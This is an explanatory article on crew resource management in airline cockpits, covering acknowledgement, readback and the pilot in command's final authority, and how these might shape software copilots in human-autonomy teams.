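# Crew resource management as a template for human-autonomy teams: acknowledgement and final authority

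## What is crew resource management, and why apply it to software?

Crew resource management (CRM) is the training airline pilots receive in working as a team, separate from their training in handling the aircraft. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, takes a common definition of CRM from the psychologist John Lauber: the use of all available information, equipment and people to fly safely and efficiently. Airlines developed CRM around 1980 for all-human crews. Researchers have since proposed that an automated system that takes over part of a pilot's work should follow the same rules. Some have written software that follows two of them. It waits for the other crew member to acknowledge what it said, and it leaves the final decision to the pilot in command, who is legally responsible for the flight.

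### Two accidents

By the 1970s, jet engines and better instruments had made mechanical failures much rarer, and most remaining accidents had to do with the crew. Two of these accidents contributed more than most to the development of crew resource management (CRM).

On the night of 29 December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 lowered the landing gear on the approach to Miami and did not get the green light that confirms the nose gear is locked. The gear had locked, but both bulbs in the light had burned out. According to *Lockheed Model L-1011*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, the captain climbed to 2,000 feet and had the first officer engage the autopilot. He never gave either himself or the first officer the sole task of flying. The two pilots struggled with the light's jammed housing while the flight engineer climbed below the cockpit floor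 to look at the gear. The autopilot stopped holding altitude, possibly because the captain leaned on the control wheel as he turned to speak to the engineer. A single chime sounded when the aircraft had strayed 250 feet from its set altitude, and nobody reacted. A controller saw 900 feet on his display, doubted the reading, and asked only how things were coming along. "We did something to the altitude," the first officer said, seconds before the aircraft hit the Everglades. The crash killed 101 people.

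United Airlines Flight 173 was approaching Portland, Oregon, on 28 December 1978 when a corroded part gave way as the landing gear came down. The captain chose to circle at 5,000 feet while the crew investigated. According to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61*, the aircraft then had about 13,300 pounds of fuel and was burning about 13,200 pounds an hour, so it could stay up for roughly an hour. After about that long, it ran out of fuel and crashed six miles from the airport, killing ten of the 189 people aboard.

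The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) established in its 1979 report that the fuel gauges had been accurate throughout. Sixteen minutes before he intended to land, the captain knew that 5,000 pounds of fuel remained. He expected to land with 4,000, although the aircraft would burn at least 3,000 before then. The flight engineer warned him that another fifteen minutes would "really run us low on fuel here". The first officer made several indirect remarks about fuel and gave a direct opinion only after the first engine had stopped. Apparently, no one had the specific job of watching the fuel. The NTSB observed that a captain's stature and manner can pressure the rest of the crew to conform, and it recommended assertiveness training for all airline crews.

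The captain of Flight 173 heard about the fuel, but he never gave the crew any sign that he had converted the pounds remaining into minutes of flight, and nobody insisted on one.

### From personality to procedure

At a NASA workshop for airlines in 1979, researchers traced most crashes involving human error to failures of communication, decision making and leadership. A simulator study by H. P. Ruffell Smith, published the same year, supported this finding. The workshop gave the new training its first name, cockpit resource management. United Airlines started the first comprehensive American course in 1981, according to *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* by Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, or in 1980, according to *CRM in the Cockpit* (2025).

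The early courses came almost directly from corporate management training. Pilots diagnosed their own managerial style and played games such as "Lost on the Moon", in which they ranked supplies needed for survival. Some pilots called it charm school. Their complaint had some merit, because the courses recommended general attitudes without specifying what a pilot should do in a cockpit, and attitudes are hard to measure and even harder to apply in flight.

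Over the next two decades, airlines shifted their training towards behaviour that an instructor could see and grade. In the mid-1980s, "cockpit resource management" became "crew resource management" as courses began to focus on group dynamics. The courses later included cabin staff and dispatchers. From 1990, the FAA offered airlines more freedom in designing their training if they taught CRM as part of technical training and had crews practise it on complete simulated flights. Several airlines added CRM steps to their checklists. The audit office of the US Congress reported that the FAA would require every airline to have CRM training for its pilots in place by March 1998 (GAO, 1997).

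The training had come to include concrete routines, such as one that Shively and colleagues describe. A pilot who is about to change an autopilot setting first says so aloud. The other pilot checks the change against what the crew is trying to do and answers, usually in words. Both then watch whether the aircraft does what they expected.

Threat and error management is the framework that now connects these routines. A threat is a hazard the crew must deal with, such as a storm on the route or an inexperienced colleague. Errors are the crew's own mistakes, which the framework treats as inevitable. Helmreich and colleagues describe three lines of defence: avoid the error, trap it before it takes effect, or limit its consequences. Suppose a pilot is entering a route into the flight computer, and one wrong position would take the aircraft into a mountain. A careful briefing on the approach makes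 the mistake less likely. If it happens anyway, the other pilot should catch it by checking the entry before the computer executes it. If both defences fail, a pilot who keeps comparing the aircraft's position with the terrain may still notice in time.

Helmreich and colleagues thought that accident rates could never show how well CRM works, because accidents are too rare and the courses too varied. Observers on ordinary flights did see crews behave differently where airlines combined CRM courses with simulator practice and repeat training. But pilots' approval of the basic ideas slipped within a few years, even with refreshers, and a small group in every airline rejected the ideas outright. A significant share of pilots also ignored the advice to verify and acknowledge changes to the flight computer, which is somewhat discouraging for anyone hoping to build on that habit.

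The best-known success of crew resource management is a single case, United Flight 232 in 1989. The crew lost all hydraulic control of their DC-10, brought an off-duty instructor into the cockpit and steered to Sioux City, Iowa, using only engine thrust. Of the 296 people aboard, 184 survived. *CRM in the Cockpit* analyses how the four men worked on the problem together, and cautions that some details of the accident may not generalise.

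### The skills and the crew

Shively and colleagues take nine skills from a standard textbook. Communication underlies the rest, and it is complete only when the sender has had feedback from the receiver. In a briefing, the crew agrees on a plan, and it briefs again when conditions change. Backup behaviour means moving work from an overloaded crew member to one with spare capacity. In mutual monitoring, each pilot watches for the other's mistakes and signs of strain, and takes correction without offence. Leadership is the captain's task of keeping everybody engaged and using each person's strengths. For good decision making, the crew must compare several options before choosing one, with an attitude of "what is right, not who is right". Assertiveness means that a junior member must volunteer information while staying open to persuasion. Adaptability means dropping a plan that no longer makes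 sense. Shared situation awareness is a common, accurate picture of what is going on, and most of the other skills help to maintain it.

The two pilots on today's airliners differ in rank and in what they are doing at the moment. The captain is normally the pilot in command, and the first officer is a qualified pilot who serves under the captain. The pilot flying controls the flight path, while the pilot monitoring checks it and usually handles the radio. Either pilot can do either job. On Flight 401 the first officer was flying, and the captain could have taken over the controls and left him to deal with the light bulb. In an emergency a captain may instead give the first officer both the flying and the radio to be free to think. Until 2004, FAA guidance called the pilot monitoring the "pilot not flying". The FAA changed the term in *Crew Resource Management Training* (2004) to stress that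 monitoring is a job in itself.

The distinction between duties and rank matters for software because the word "copilot" blurs it. A program may take over much of the monitoring pilot's work without acquiring anyone's rank.

### From tool to teammate

In human-autonomy teaming, people and automated systems depend on each other and coordinate to complete a task. Researchers in the field distinguish teammates from tools, and the equipment on Flight 401 was a set of tools. The autopilot held an altitude while that function was engaged, and the altitude alert chimed once, whether or not anybody heard it. A good human colleague who noticed the descent would have kept trying to alert the pilots until one of them responded.

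An automated teammate would have to do something comparable, as well as give reasons for its suggestions and take account of what the pilot knows. If a passenger falls ill, the software may have better figures on fuel and flying time to each airport, while the pilot may know which town has the right hospital. The proposal is about how the software should behave in an exchange, so calling it a teammate doesn't require anyone to believe that it has loyalties or intentions.

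Part of the reason for the proposal is that flight crews have been shrinking for decades. Long-range airliners of the mid-twentieth century could carry five people on the flight deck: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Shively and colleagues note that computers removed the need for the navigator and, together with more reliable aircraft, the need for the flight engineer. Reduced-crew operations would go further and leave fewer than two pilots at the controls for part or all of a flight. Airlines have a financial interest in this because pilots are expensive and long flights carry extra ones so that the crew can rest.

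Pairing a human pilot with software also comes up in urban air mobility, the idea of short flights for the general public over and around cities. Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) present a case study in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* in which one human pilot flies with a program as copilot. They call the program an increasingly autonomous system, meaning it has more autonomous functions than systems in use today.

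A second pilot shares the work and checks the first pilot. Automation can take over the work fairly directly, but the check is harder to replace. The NTSB valued the junior officers on Flight 173 for the redundancy they should have provided. Anyone who wants software to provide that check needs a description of how a good second crew member behaves, and CRM offers one that has already been tried on people. CRM also became procedural over time, which makes it easier to implement in software. A programmer couldn't implement a seminar on managerial style, but a rule such as "state the change, then wait for the answer" is almost specific enough to program.

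CRM is far from a perfect fit for software. Much of CRM exists because junior officers are afraid to contradict captains, a problem software doesn't have. Shively and colleagues concede, however, that getting the human to listen is still difficult.

### The two rules

Bhattacharyya and colleagues took two rules for their program from crew resource management. Under the acknowledgement rule, a crew member who passes on information waits for a response to be sure the other person has received it. Under the rule of final authority, the pilot in command listens to the others' input and then makes the final decision. An acknowledgement shows only that the message arrived, so the pilot may still have misunderstood it or may disagree.

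An invented exchange, with fuel figures close to those of Flight 173, shows both rules at work. Two pilots are circling with a landing gear warning. The first officer, who is monitoring, says, "Fuel is five thousand pounds. That's about twenty minutes. I recommend we start the approach now." The captain is looking at the warning light and doesn't reply. Because he hasn't acknowledged the message, she doesn't assume that he knows, so she addresses him by rank and repeats it. He answers, "Five thousand, twenty minutes. We'll give the cabin two more minutes, then go in." By repeating her figures, he shows that he heard them correctly and gives her some evidence that he is thinking of the fuel in minutes. She recommended starting the approach immediately, but he has chosen to wait, and that decision is his to make.

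## How does waiting for acknowledgement work, and does it prevent errors?

A sender who waits for an acknowledgement can notice when a message never arrived. If the reply repeats the message, the sender can also notice when it was received incorrectly. Studies of radio traffic suggest that controllers correct roughly half of the mistakes pilots make when repeating instructions. The evidence that crews who acknowledge more make fewer errors overall is weaker, because it consists of correlations among a small number of crews.

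### Closing the loop

Shively and colleagues describe a three-step model that instructors can teach in a CRM seminar. One person sends a message, another receives it, and the receiver gives feedback. If the sender gets no feedback, they keep trying, by other means if necessary.

A copilot flying from New York to Boston was a little late in making sure the captain had heard a warning. The copilot described the incident in the early years of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports from pilots and controllers. The aircraft should have levelled off at 21,000 feet, but the captain had misread his altimeter by 1,000 feet and kept climbing. At 21,300 feet the copilot mentioned the altitude, but not forcefully enough, and the captain didn't hear. The copilot then repeated it and pointed at the altimeter, and the climb stopped at 21,600 feet. The copilot wrote that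 the captain was quite approachable and that the hesitation was just a bad habit.

In a readback, the receiver repeats the message so that the sender can compare it with the original, which a bare acknowledgement such as "roger" does not allow. If the two differ, the sender restates the message and the receiver reads it back again until they match. Strict closed-loop communication also requires the sender to confirm a correct readback. On a busy frequency, controllers often skip this confirmation and let silence mean "correct", so a pilot cannot tell whether the controller checked the readback or missed it.

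Crews also follow a two-communication rule for unanswered calls. A monitoring pilot whose second call goes unanswered prepares to take over. The Flight Safety Foundation (1988) argued that the rule's real purpose is to prompt an answer to the first call.

### What a reply can show

A reply may show that the receiver heard the message, understood it, agrees with it or will act on it, but most replies show less than the sender would like to believe. For example, a controller might tell an airliner at 15,000 feet to descend to 11,000 feet after passing a certain radio beacon, and the pilot working the radio might hear 10,000.

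Suppose a pilot mishears "eleven thousand" as "ten thousand". If the pilot says only "roger", the controller learns that the radio works and that somebody was listening. Waiting for that reply would catch a blocked transmission, but it doesn't catch the mishearing, and the two carry on with different numbers. If the pilot instead reads back "ten thousand after the beacon", a controller who is paying attention can correct the error by saying "negative, eleven thousand", which the pilot then repeats.

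A pilot can read an instruction back perfectly and still misunderstand it. For example, a crew told to descend after passing a beacon might repeat the instruction correctly but start down at once because it believes it has already passed the beacon. To expose this mistake, the pilot would have to say something that the controller had not said, such as "so we stay at fifteen thousand for another ten miles?" Hospitals use a similar technique called teach-back, in which the receiver puts the information into their own words.

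The crew may also understand the instruction but think it is a bad idea, for example because there is a thunderstorm at 11,000 feet. Repeating the altitude does not reveal this disagreement, so someone has to object. On one approach to Chicago, a first officer told the captain that the controller wanted them to slow from 250 knots to 180. The captain replied that he would do what he wanted. The first officer passed on the instruction at least twice more and got the same kind of answer. The controller then told them that they had almost hit another aircraft. The captain had evidently heard the instruction, so further acknowledgement would not have helped.

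Even a willing crew may forget an instruction or be slow to act on it. Australia's aviation regulator, CASA (2021), treats acknowledging and acting as separate steps. It describes a good listener in the cockpit as someone who acknowledges, asks questions if unsure, and then does what the speaker requested. *A Methodology for Quantifying Response Times for Deconfliction Actions Through ATC Communications* also separates them, defining a pilot's response time as the interval between receiving a clearance and starting the manoeuvre. A delay of a few seconds can leave an aircraft well away from where the controller expects it. In the invented case, someone has to watch the altimeter to find out whether the aircraft levels off at 11,000 feet.

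Short replies are dangerous mainly because the two people may think they answer different questions. Just after take-off from Atlanta, a busy captain said, "075, the heading, right?" The first officer gave him an odd look and said something like "Yeah, OK". The captain took this as confirmation that the controller had assigned a heading of 075 degrees. The first officer thought the captain was asking his opinion of the direction, and it seemed good to him. The heading was wrong, another aircraft had just taken off from a different runway, and the controller had to turn the captain's plane away immediately. A software copilot that waits for a reply could easily get a similarly ambiguous "OK".

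### Checking inside the cockpit

A radio readback checks what one pilot heard, but the other pilot may be steering. A captain leaving New York's LaGuardia airport reported such a case. The controller had cleared the flight to a heading of 340 degrees, and the first officer read back 340 and set it on his own instrument. The captain had heard 240 and turned the aircraft through 340 and onto 240. Because the readback was correct, the controller had no sign of the misunderstanding over the radio.

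The routine for autopilot changes, which Shively and colleagues call verbalize, verify, monitor, can catch this kind of error. If the captain had said "left to 240" before he turned, the first officer could have answered "340". A pilot who is unsure before acting can ask a question instead, such as "Is the next turn to the right?" At an unfamiliar airport, the pilot steering calls out each turn and stopping point well before reaching it, so the other has time to disagree. A crew can also use the routine to draw in someone who has gone quiet.

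A check does not catch an error if the person checking has made the same one. The second officer at LaGuardia had also heard 240, so he would have confirmed the mistake if the captain had asked him. The third step was still available, because the airline required pilots to call out deviations from the heading, but the first officer, who knew the correct heading, said nothing as the aircraft turned past it.

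In busy moments, the verifying pilot may answer with a nod or a gesture, as long as the first pilot can see that the other is engaged. A full spoken exchange for every turn of a knob would take up a good part of an approach and interfere with radio calls and thinking. Helmreich's observers noticed that many pilots skip the verification of flight computer entries, which is perhaps unsurprising given these demands. Answering out of habit without looking is arguably worse than skipping the check, because the first pilot then believes that a second person has looked.

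The formal handover of the controls is stricter. The pilot giving up the controls normally says, "You have control," and keeps flying until the other pilot takes hold of them and answers, "I have control." Many instructors teach the first pilot to then repeat "You have control" and look across as a last check. By replying, the second pilot takes on the job as well as confirming that the message arrived. This guards against both pilots flying at once, and against neither flying, as happened on Flight 401.

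### Crews that acknowledged more made fewer errors

In *A simulator study of the interaction of pilot workload with errors, vigilance*, H. P. Ruffell Smith (1979) observed eighteen volunteer airline crews on complete simulated flights in a Boeing 747. The crews flew a routine leg from Washington to New York, then set out for London. On the second leg, they had to shut down an engine and divert, with bad weather, closed runways at the diversion airport and, later, a failed autopilot. The number of errors varied widely between crews and was higher on average when the workload was higher. A rising heart rate was not associated with more errors. The speed and order of crews' decisions seemed to depend on how well the captain used the available people and equipment.

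Foushee and Manos later analysed the cockpit voice recordings, which were complete for 12 of the 18 runs. They sorted 5,216 remarks into ten categories. Observations about the flight made up 44% and questions 25%. The 587 acknowledgements made up 11%. Agreement was a separate category with only 85 remarks, so they distinguished "I heard you" from "I think you're right".

Crews that acknowledged more made fewer errors in total, with a correlation of −0.68, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation and zero would be none. For errors in operating the aircraft's systems, such as misreading instruments or mishandling an engine, the correlation was −0.61. Both correlations are large, but they come from only twelve crews. The standard 95% confidence interval around −0.68 runs from about −0.17 to −0.90, so the real relation could be anywhere from slight to very strong. Foushee and Manos also compared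 many kinds of remark with several kinds of error, and that many comparisons will produce some strong correlations by chance.

Foushee and Manos suggested that acknowledgement might help in two ways. It confirms that information was received, and it encourages the person who offered it to offer more. Both are plausible, but the causation could just as easily run the other way, because crew members may become too busy to answer one another after a mistake. A capable captain might also explain both the acknowledgements and the low number of errors. Foushee and Manos raised the problem of causal direction when discussing agreement, which had a similar correlation with total errors (−0.61), and it applies equally to acknowledgement. They also warned against concluding that crews should simply talk more.

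Incident reports show how a missing acknowledgement can mislead a crew. Foushee and Manos found 88 reports to NASA's system that clearly involved communication problems within the cockpit, and in over 15% of them somebody wrongly believed that information had got across. During one landing at Newark, an automatic warning began to sound "pull up", although the approach looked normal. The flight engineer asked the captain whether he wanted it cancelled. The captain couldn't make out the words over the alarm and didn't answer, so the engineer took his silence for a yes and switched the warning off. The captain had meanwhile extended the flaps further, and when the noise stopped he had good reason to think the flaps had fixed the problem. He learned while taxiing that the engineer had switched the warning off. Since crews choose which incidents to report, these cases can't show how often such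 misunderstandings happen.

Rowen, Grabowski and colleagues (2019) cite research by Härgestam and colleagues, who study hospital trauma teams, as linking closed-loop communication with fewer errors and better performance. Like the simulator correlations, this link cannot separate the effect of closing the loop from the effect of having a well-run team.

### How often readback catches the mistake

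Radio recordings are better evidence of whether errors get corrected, because a listener can hear the correction. Jameel and Helmke work at the German Aerospace Center on software that follows conversations between pilots and controllers. According to their 2023 paper, *Lessons Learned from the Speech Recognition and Understanding project HAAWAII*, pilots make an error in 1–4% of readbacks, and 40–60% of those errors go undetected. Researchers call an undetected readback error a hearback error, because the controller had the chance to hear it. Together, these ranges mean that 4 to 24 of every 1,000 readbacks contain an undetected error. Counts from American control towers in the 1990s were at the low end of both ranges, with errors in 1% of readbacks or fewer, of which 40% went uncorrected.

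So a readback lets the controller correct about half of the errors it exposes. This benefit doesn't depend on a comparison between good crews and bad ones, but it is modest for a procedure whose whole purpose is to be checked. The figures also don't directly measure accidents avoided. Some pilots heard the instruction correctly but misspoke, and would have flown the right altitude anyway. The count also leaves out errors like the one at LaGuardia, because the readback was correct.

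Controllers miss errors partly because people tend to hear what they expect, and a controller who has just said "eleven thousand" expects to hear it again. In American studies from the 1990s, pilots also made more readback errors as controllers packed more into each transmission. The researchers recommended shorter messages, but two short instructions need two readbacks and take up more time on the frequency. Pilots can learn to give more complete replies. In American samples, the share of full readbacks rose from 60% in 1996 to more than 82% in 2004, although pilots still made the most errors on headings and radio frequencies.

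Jameel and Helmke's project also tried to build a program to help the controller by comparing each instruction with its readback and flagging any mismatch. This was hard because errors are rare. According to slides from the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for air traffic research, the team checked about 2,000 samples of communication from 7.7 hours of speech and found 87 readback errors. That is about 4%, at the top of the usual range, but still far too few errors to train the software. The team therefore generated 129,000 artificial exchanges, 79,000 of them with errors of eight kinds.

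### Pilots in separate places

While studying whether one of two pilots could work from the ground, NASA found that pilots who sit side by side acknowledge a good deal without speaking. *Human-Automation Teaming*, by Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, summarises the first experiment, in which ten two-pilot crews dealt with problems that forced them to divert. Each crew flew some scenarios together and some from separate stations with a voice link.

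In a shared cockpit, a pilot can acknowledge a change to the controls with a glance or a gesture. When the pilots were apart, they sometimes forgot to acknowledge changes, and otherwise they needed a lot of extra talk to make up for what they could no longer see. They became unsure who was doing what. Battiste and colleagues give "Do I have the aircraft or do you?" as a typical question, along with whether the partner was entering the altitude or had already put something into the flight computer. Despite this confusion, the researchers found no difference in the flying between the two arrangements.

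NASA then built a set of tools to replace the missing cues. *Effectiveness of Advanced Collaboration Tools on Crew Communication in Reduced Crew Operations*, by Ligda, Fischer and colleagues, describes six small indicators for speed, heading, altitude, the flight computer, the radio and the role of pilot flying. Each pilot's own duties appeared in green and the partner's in white. When one pilot changed the speed, a voice at both stations said "speed", and the new value appeared once it had settled. The pilots could also see each other on video and look at the same electronic chart. Only the pilot accepting the controls could switch the role of pilot flying, so the software preserved the most important feature of the spoken handover, which is that a pilot cannot give up control until the other accepts it.

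To test the tools, eighteen crews each flew six difficult scenarios in a Boeing 737 simulator, for a total of 108 flights. In a third of the flights, both pilots were in the cockpit. In the rest, the captain started alone and soon called for help from the first officer at a ground station, using either a voice link alone or a voice link plus the tools. Every flight ended without an accident. The crews chose the same diversion airport as the experts in 78% of flights with both pilots in the cockpit, 81% with voice only, and 78% with voice and the tools. Neither these results nor the other measures of performance differed significantly between the three setups.

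Crews with the tools did talk to each other for longer, averaging 7 minutes 56 seconds compared with 6 minutes 40 seconds for crews with voice only. Acknowledgements and discussion of decisions made up a larger share of what they said, and descriptions of the situation and of who was doing what made up a smaller share. Ligda and colleagues suggest that the indicators had already made the situation and roles clear, which freed the pilots to think about where to land. This may be right, but the shift was very small. The statistical test covered 13,324 remarks, enough to make almost any difference significant, and its result corresponds to an effect size (Cramér's V) of about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test also treats every remark as independent, although all of them came from the same 18 crews. Ligda and colleagues compared only the two conditions in which pilots were separated, so we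 don't know whether the tools restored acknowledgement to the level seen when pilots sit together.

The tools also had drawbacks. Many captains sometimes found the video distracting, and a few pilots would have preferred a view of the instrument panel so they could see their partner's hands at work. Pilots also asked for fewer spoken announcements. Ligda and colleagues worried about a false sense of sharedness, in which two people look at the same chart and assume they read it the same way. Earlier studies had found that pilots with similar experience drew different conclusions from the same cues. A display can show that information reached both stations, much as "roger" does, but not that both pilots understood it the same way.

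In later work on the ground station, five airline dispatchers and five pilots tried a version that could speak and take spoken commands while they monitored many aircraft at once. Its synthetic voice talked over both the operator and the pilot instead of waiting for a gap before asking for an answer, as a considerate colleague usually does.

The pilots' union ALPA, which campaigns to keep two pilots in the cockpit, cites NASA's simulations as evidence that coordination suffers when pilots are apart. Confusion did increase in the first experiment. ALPA goes further and says that replacing gestures with words gives the pilot an impractical number of extra tasks, but the crews in both experiments coped, and flew about as well apart as together. This is limited reassurance, because the scenarios differed so much from one another that Ligda and colleagues did not expect the flight data to show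 a difference. All 28 crews avoided an accident, but that is also too small a sample to tell us much about a kind of error that might matter once in many thousands of flights.

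## What does it mean for one pilot to have the final say?

The pilot in command makes the final decisions about a flight and answers for the result, even when somebody else is flying. Crew resource management requires the rest of the crew to speak up, but it doesn't let them outvote the captain. Accident records suggest that this arrangement works worst when the captain is also flying. Software complicates the arrangement further, because a pilot can hand a decision to a program but still has to answer for it.

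### What the law gives the pilot in command

ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, maintains the international rules of the air. Its *Annex 2* defines the pilot in command as the pilot the operator, usually an airline, puts in command and makes responsible for the safe conduct of the flight. Command is therefore assigned for a particular flight. When two captains fly together, for example, the airline makes one of them pilot in command and the other serves as copilot (Becker, 2024, *Flight crew teamwork and decision-making*).

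Under the ICAO rules, the pilot appointed to command an aircraft has final authority over it and must see that it follows the rules of the air, "whether manipulating the controls or not". In US law, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), likewise makes this pilot directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and the final authority on it. For airlines, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also gives the captain full authority, "without limitation", over the other crew members and their duties.

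The pilot in command may also break rules when safety demands it. In the United States, the pilot may do this only in an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, and only as far as the emergency requires. If a fire breaks out, the pilot can leave the assigned altitude without waiting for permission, but can't use the fire to justify an unrelated shortcut an hour later. The head of the FAA may ask for a written report on any rule broken in the emergency. ICAO requires that a departure from its rules be absolutely necessary for safety, but doesn't mention emergencies.

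Except in an emergency, the pilot in command has to follow the rules. The captain who refused to slow down on the approach to Chicago apparently had no emergency. His final authority let him settle an argument inside the cockpit but didn't entitle him to ignore the controller.

### Authority, responsibility, control and expertise

"Being in charge" covers several things that usually go together. *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a paper by Blanks, Cook and colleagues for the standards body ASTM, defines authority as the power to give orders or make decisions, responsibility as the duty to carry a task through to a successful end, and accountability as the obligation to answer for an action. Pilots and lawyers often use "responsibility" to mean both the duty and the accountability. Control of the aircraft and expertise are also separate, since the person who knows most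 about a problem may have neither the controls nor the authority.

On United Flight 232, a DC-10 that lost its hydraulics, an off-duty instructor steered with the throttles while the captain stayed in command. The instructor taught other pilots to fly the DC-10, so he may well have known the aircraft better than the captain did. But the captain could have told him to stop at any moment, and would have been accountable if the instructor had mishandled the engines.

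A captain has the final say even when another crew member is flying or is better qualified for a task. First officers fly about half of all airline flights, but the captain remains responsible. The US airline rule also gives captains authority over duties they are not certified to perform. When airliners had three-person crews, for example, a captain could give orders to the flight engineer without being qualified to do the engineer's job.

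Blanks and colleagues similarly distinguish between control authority and command authority for machines. An autopilot has limited control authority, which the pilot can take back by switching it off. Command authority includes the power to set rules aside in an emergency, and US regulations give that power only to the pilot in command, not to the airline.

### Why crews don't vote

Under CRM, junior crew members must say what they think, forcefully if necessary, and then help carry out the captain's decision even if they argued against it. The captain must invite their opinions and take them seriously, but may still decide against all of them.

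A vote would give every opinion the same weight, although crew members rarely have the same information. When the captain leaving LaGuardia turned to the wrong heading, the second officer had misheard it too, and only the first officer had it right. The crew would have voted two to one for the wrong heading. One clear objection would have been enough, because the captain could then have asked the controller.

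When two pilots disagree, there is no majority to settle the matter, and the aircraft can't stop while they talk it over, so one of them has to decide. Giving one pilot the final say also leaves little doubt about who has to explain the decision afterwards.

Flight 173 is probably the best argument for having the crew vote. It ran out of fuel near Portland while both junior officers were thinking about fuel, and a formal vote would have forced them to take a position. But a captain can get much the same benefit by asking each person for a view before giving his own.

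The final say also depends on the captain being able to use it. Under the two-communication rule, a monitoring pilot of any rank may have to take over. Becker notes that FAA guidance from 2022 calls for every pilot to practise taking control from the monitoring role, while European rules require this only for captains who train others. His surveys suggest that pilots are generally reluctant to take control.

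### When the captain is flying

Becker, an airline pilot, wrote his doctoral thesis on how crews divide their roles. He collected 2,293 accidents and incidents in commercial aviation worldwide from 2000 to 2020, leaving out those with purely technical causes and those involving more than one aircraft. He could establish which pilot was flying in 841 of them. Becker and Ayton (2024) published the same analysis in a journal as *Effects of flight crew role assignment on aviation accidents and incidents*.

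| | Captain flying | First officer flying |
|---|---|---|
| All 841 events | 597 (71%) | 244 (29%) |
| Aircraft destroyed or beyond repair | 163 (80%) | 41 (20%) |
| Events with deaths | 72 (80%) | 18 (20%) |
| Deaths | 4,079 (77%) | 1,239 (23%) |
| Bird and wildlife strikes (separate sample) | 14 (47%) | 16 (53%) |

The captain was flying in 71% of the serious events, which is more than chance would predict only if captains fly less than 71% of the time. Airline pilots normally take turns, so captains should fly about half the time. Becker checked this using collisions with birds and other wildlife, which should happen equally often whoever is flying. Of the 30 cases where he could tell who was flying, it was the captain in 14. If captains do fly half of all flights, a serious event was about 2.4 times as likely with the captain flying as with the first officer.

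With only thirty cases, however, captains could have been flying anywhere from about 30% to 64% of the time, and at 64% the ratio would fall from 2.4 to 1.4. The result also depends on how flights are counted when the controls changed hands. Becker counted the captain as flying if, for example, a first officer bounced a landing and the captain took over and crashed. When he reassigned every such case to the first officer, along with those where both pilots used the controls at once, the captain's share fell to 58%. Both problems would have to be near their worst to explain the whole difference, which seems unlikely, but the effect could be much smaller than 2.4.

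I would be more worried that captains fly the harder half of the flights.

Some airlines and regulators require the captain to fly in very low visibility or at difficult airports such as Aspen and Funchal, and a captain can always choose to take a landing that looks difficult. Birds hit aircraft on easy and difficult flights alike, so the bird-strike check would not reveal whether captains fly more of the difficult ones.

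Earlier studies mostly had similar results. The NTSB looked at 37 major US accidents between 1978 and 1990 and found that the captain had been flying in 30, although it drew no conclusion from this. A later study of 50 American accidents found no link. In Becker's data, the share of accidents with the captain flying rose between 2000 and 2020, despite decades of CRM training and the new emphasis on monitoring.

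A simulator experiment by Behrend and Dehais, which Becker describes, avoids the problem of harder flights because everyone faced the same approach. They tested 62 commercial pilots on a landing with a tailwind for which company procedures required the crew to break off and go around. An accomplice of the opposite rank sat in the other seat and stayed passive. Only about half the pilots went around. Captains and first officers did not differ significantly when they were flying, but when they were monitoring and had to correct the other pilot, significantly more captains than first officers started a go-around.

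A 2018 review, as reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, offers several explanations. A captain who is flying has less attention left for the wider situation, and a less experienced first officer may not notice a problem or may hesitate to mention it. Nobody has established how much each contributes. Becker judged that poor teamwork played a part in 88% of the events he could assess, though he made that judgment knowing how each flight had ended. He found a link between poor teamwork and the captain flying, but only among the events that destroyed the aircraft.

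Even so, the two pilots are not in the same position when one has to correct the other. A captain who dislikes what the first officer is doing can say "I have control" and take over. In Becker's events, 52 of the 55 announced changes of control went from the first officer to the captain. A first officer has to persuade the captain or take the controls from the person with authority over her. It therefore seems unwise to rely on people to correct a leader if they must first get the leader's agreement.

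Becker suggests that airlines consider having the captain always monitor, but warns that captains might then lose their flying skills. He also proposes training both pilots to captain's standard and having them alternate command as well as flying.

A software copilot that monitors while the captain flies would take on a role that human monitors have struggled with. Letting the software fly while the captain monitors would free the captain to think, but people are not very good at watching a machine that rarely fails.

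### Can a pilot answer for a machine's decision?

Amy Pritchett, who heads the aerospace engineering department at Penn State University, focused on this weakness in a talk reported by Aerospace America (2026). She argued that a person can delegate authority to automation and take it back, but can't delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. Under the US rule, the pilot in command keeps that responsibility however much the automation does, even if the pilot is on the ground.

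Pritchett objects that designers let the automation act on its own and leave the human to watch for trouble. The human must notice a subtle problem in time and take over at once, often in a situation that pilots rarely practise. Most automation can't detect when it is reaching its limits and signal for help. The right to take back authority doesn't help much if the pilot doesn't know when to use it.

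She wants automation to announce what it is doing and why, in terms a busy pilot can grasp quickly. A human pilot might say, for example, that he will slow down if the aircraft hits turbulence. The other pilot knows what to expect and can object before it happens.

Blanks and colleagues use the words differently. They would let people delegate both authority and responsibility for a task to automation, while accountability stays with a person or an organisation. This is mostly a difference in vocabulary, but they also emphasise a different party. Pritchett stresses the pilot's legal position, whereas they think it logical for the operator to remain accountable for operational decisions made by automation, because the operator buys and configures the system and writes the procedures. They compare this to an airline that remains accountable for an engine repair done by an outside workshop.

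Answering for a decision can mean being liable for it or being able to explain it. The law can certainly hold pilots liable for decisions they couldn't follow, but explaining those decisions is harder. Suppose a fire breaks out in the cargo hold and a software copilot recommends turning left, through restricted airspace. The pilot accepts without following the software's reasoning, lands safely, and later has to explain the turn in the written report that the FAA can demand.

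If the software had shown her that the nearest runway was nine minutes away through the restricted area and 21 minutes away around it, she could explain the decision as her own. If it had shown only a new heading, she could explain why she decided to trust the software, but she couldn't answer the FAA's question about why breaking the rule was necessary.

Relying on a machine can still be reasonable. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close, and ICAO's rules mention manoeuvres based on its advice. Pilots have no time to check the calculation, but the system does one narrow job, and they know in advance what its instructions mean and how to respond. Passengers and pilots also trust engine repairs they never saw, because somebody inspected the work.

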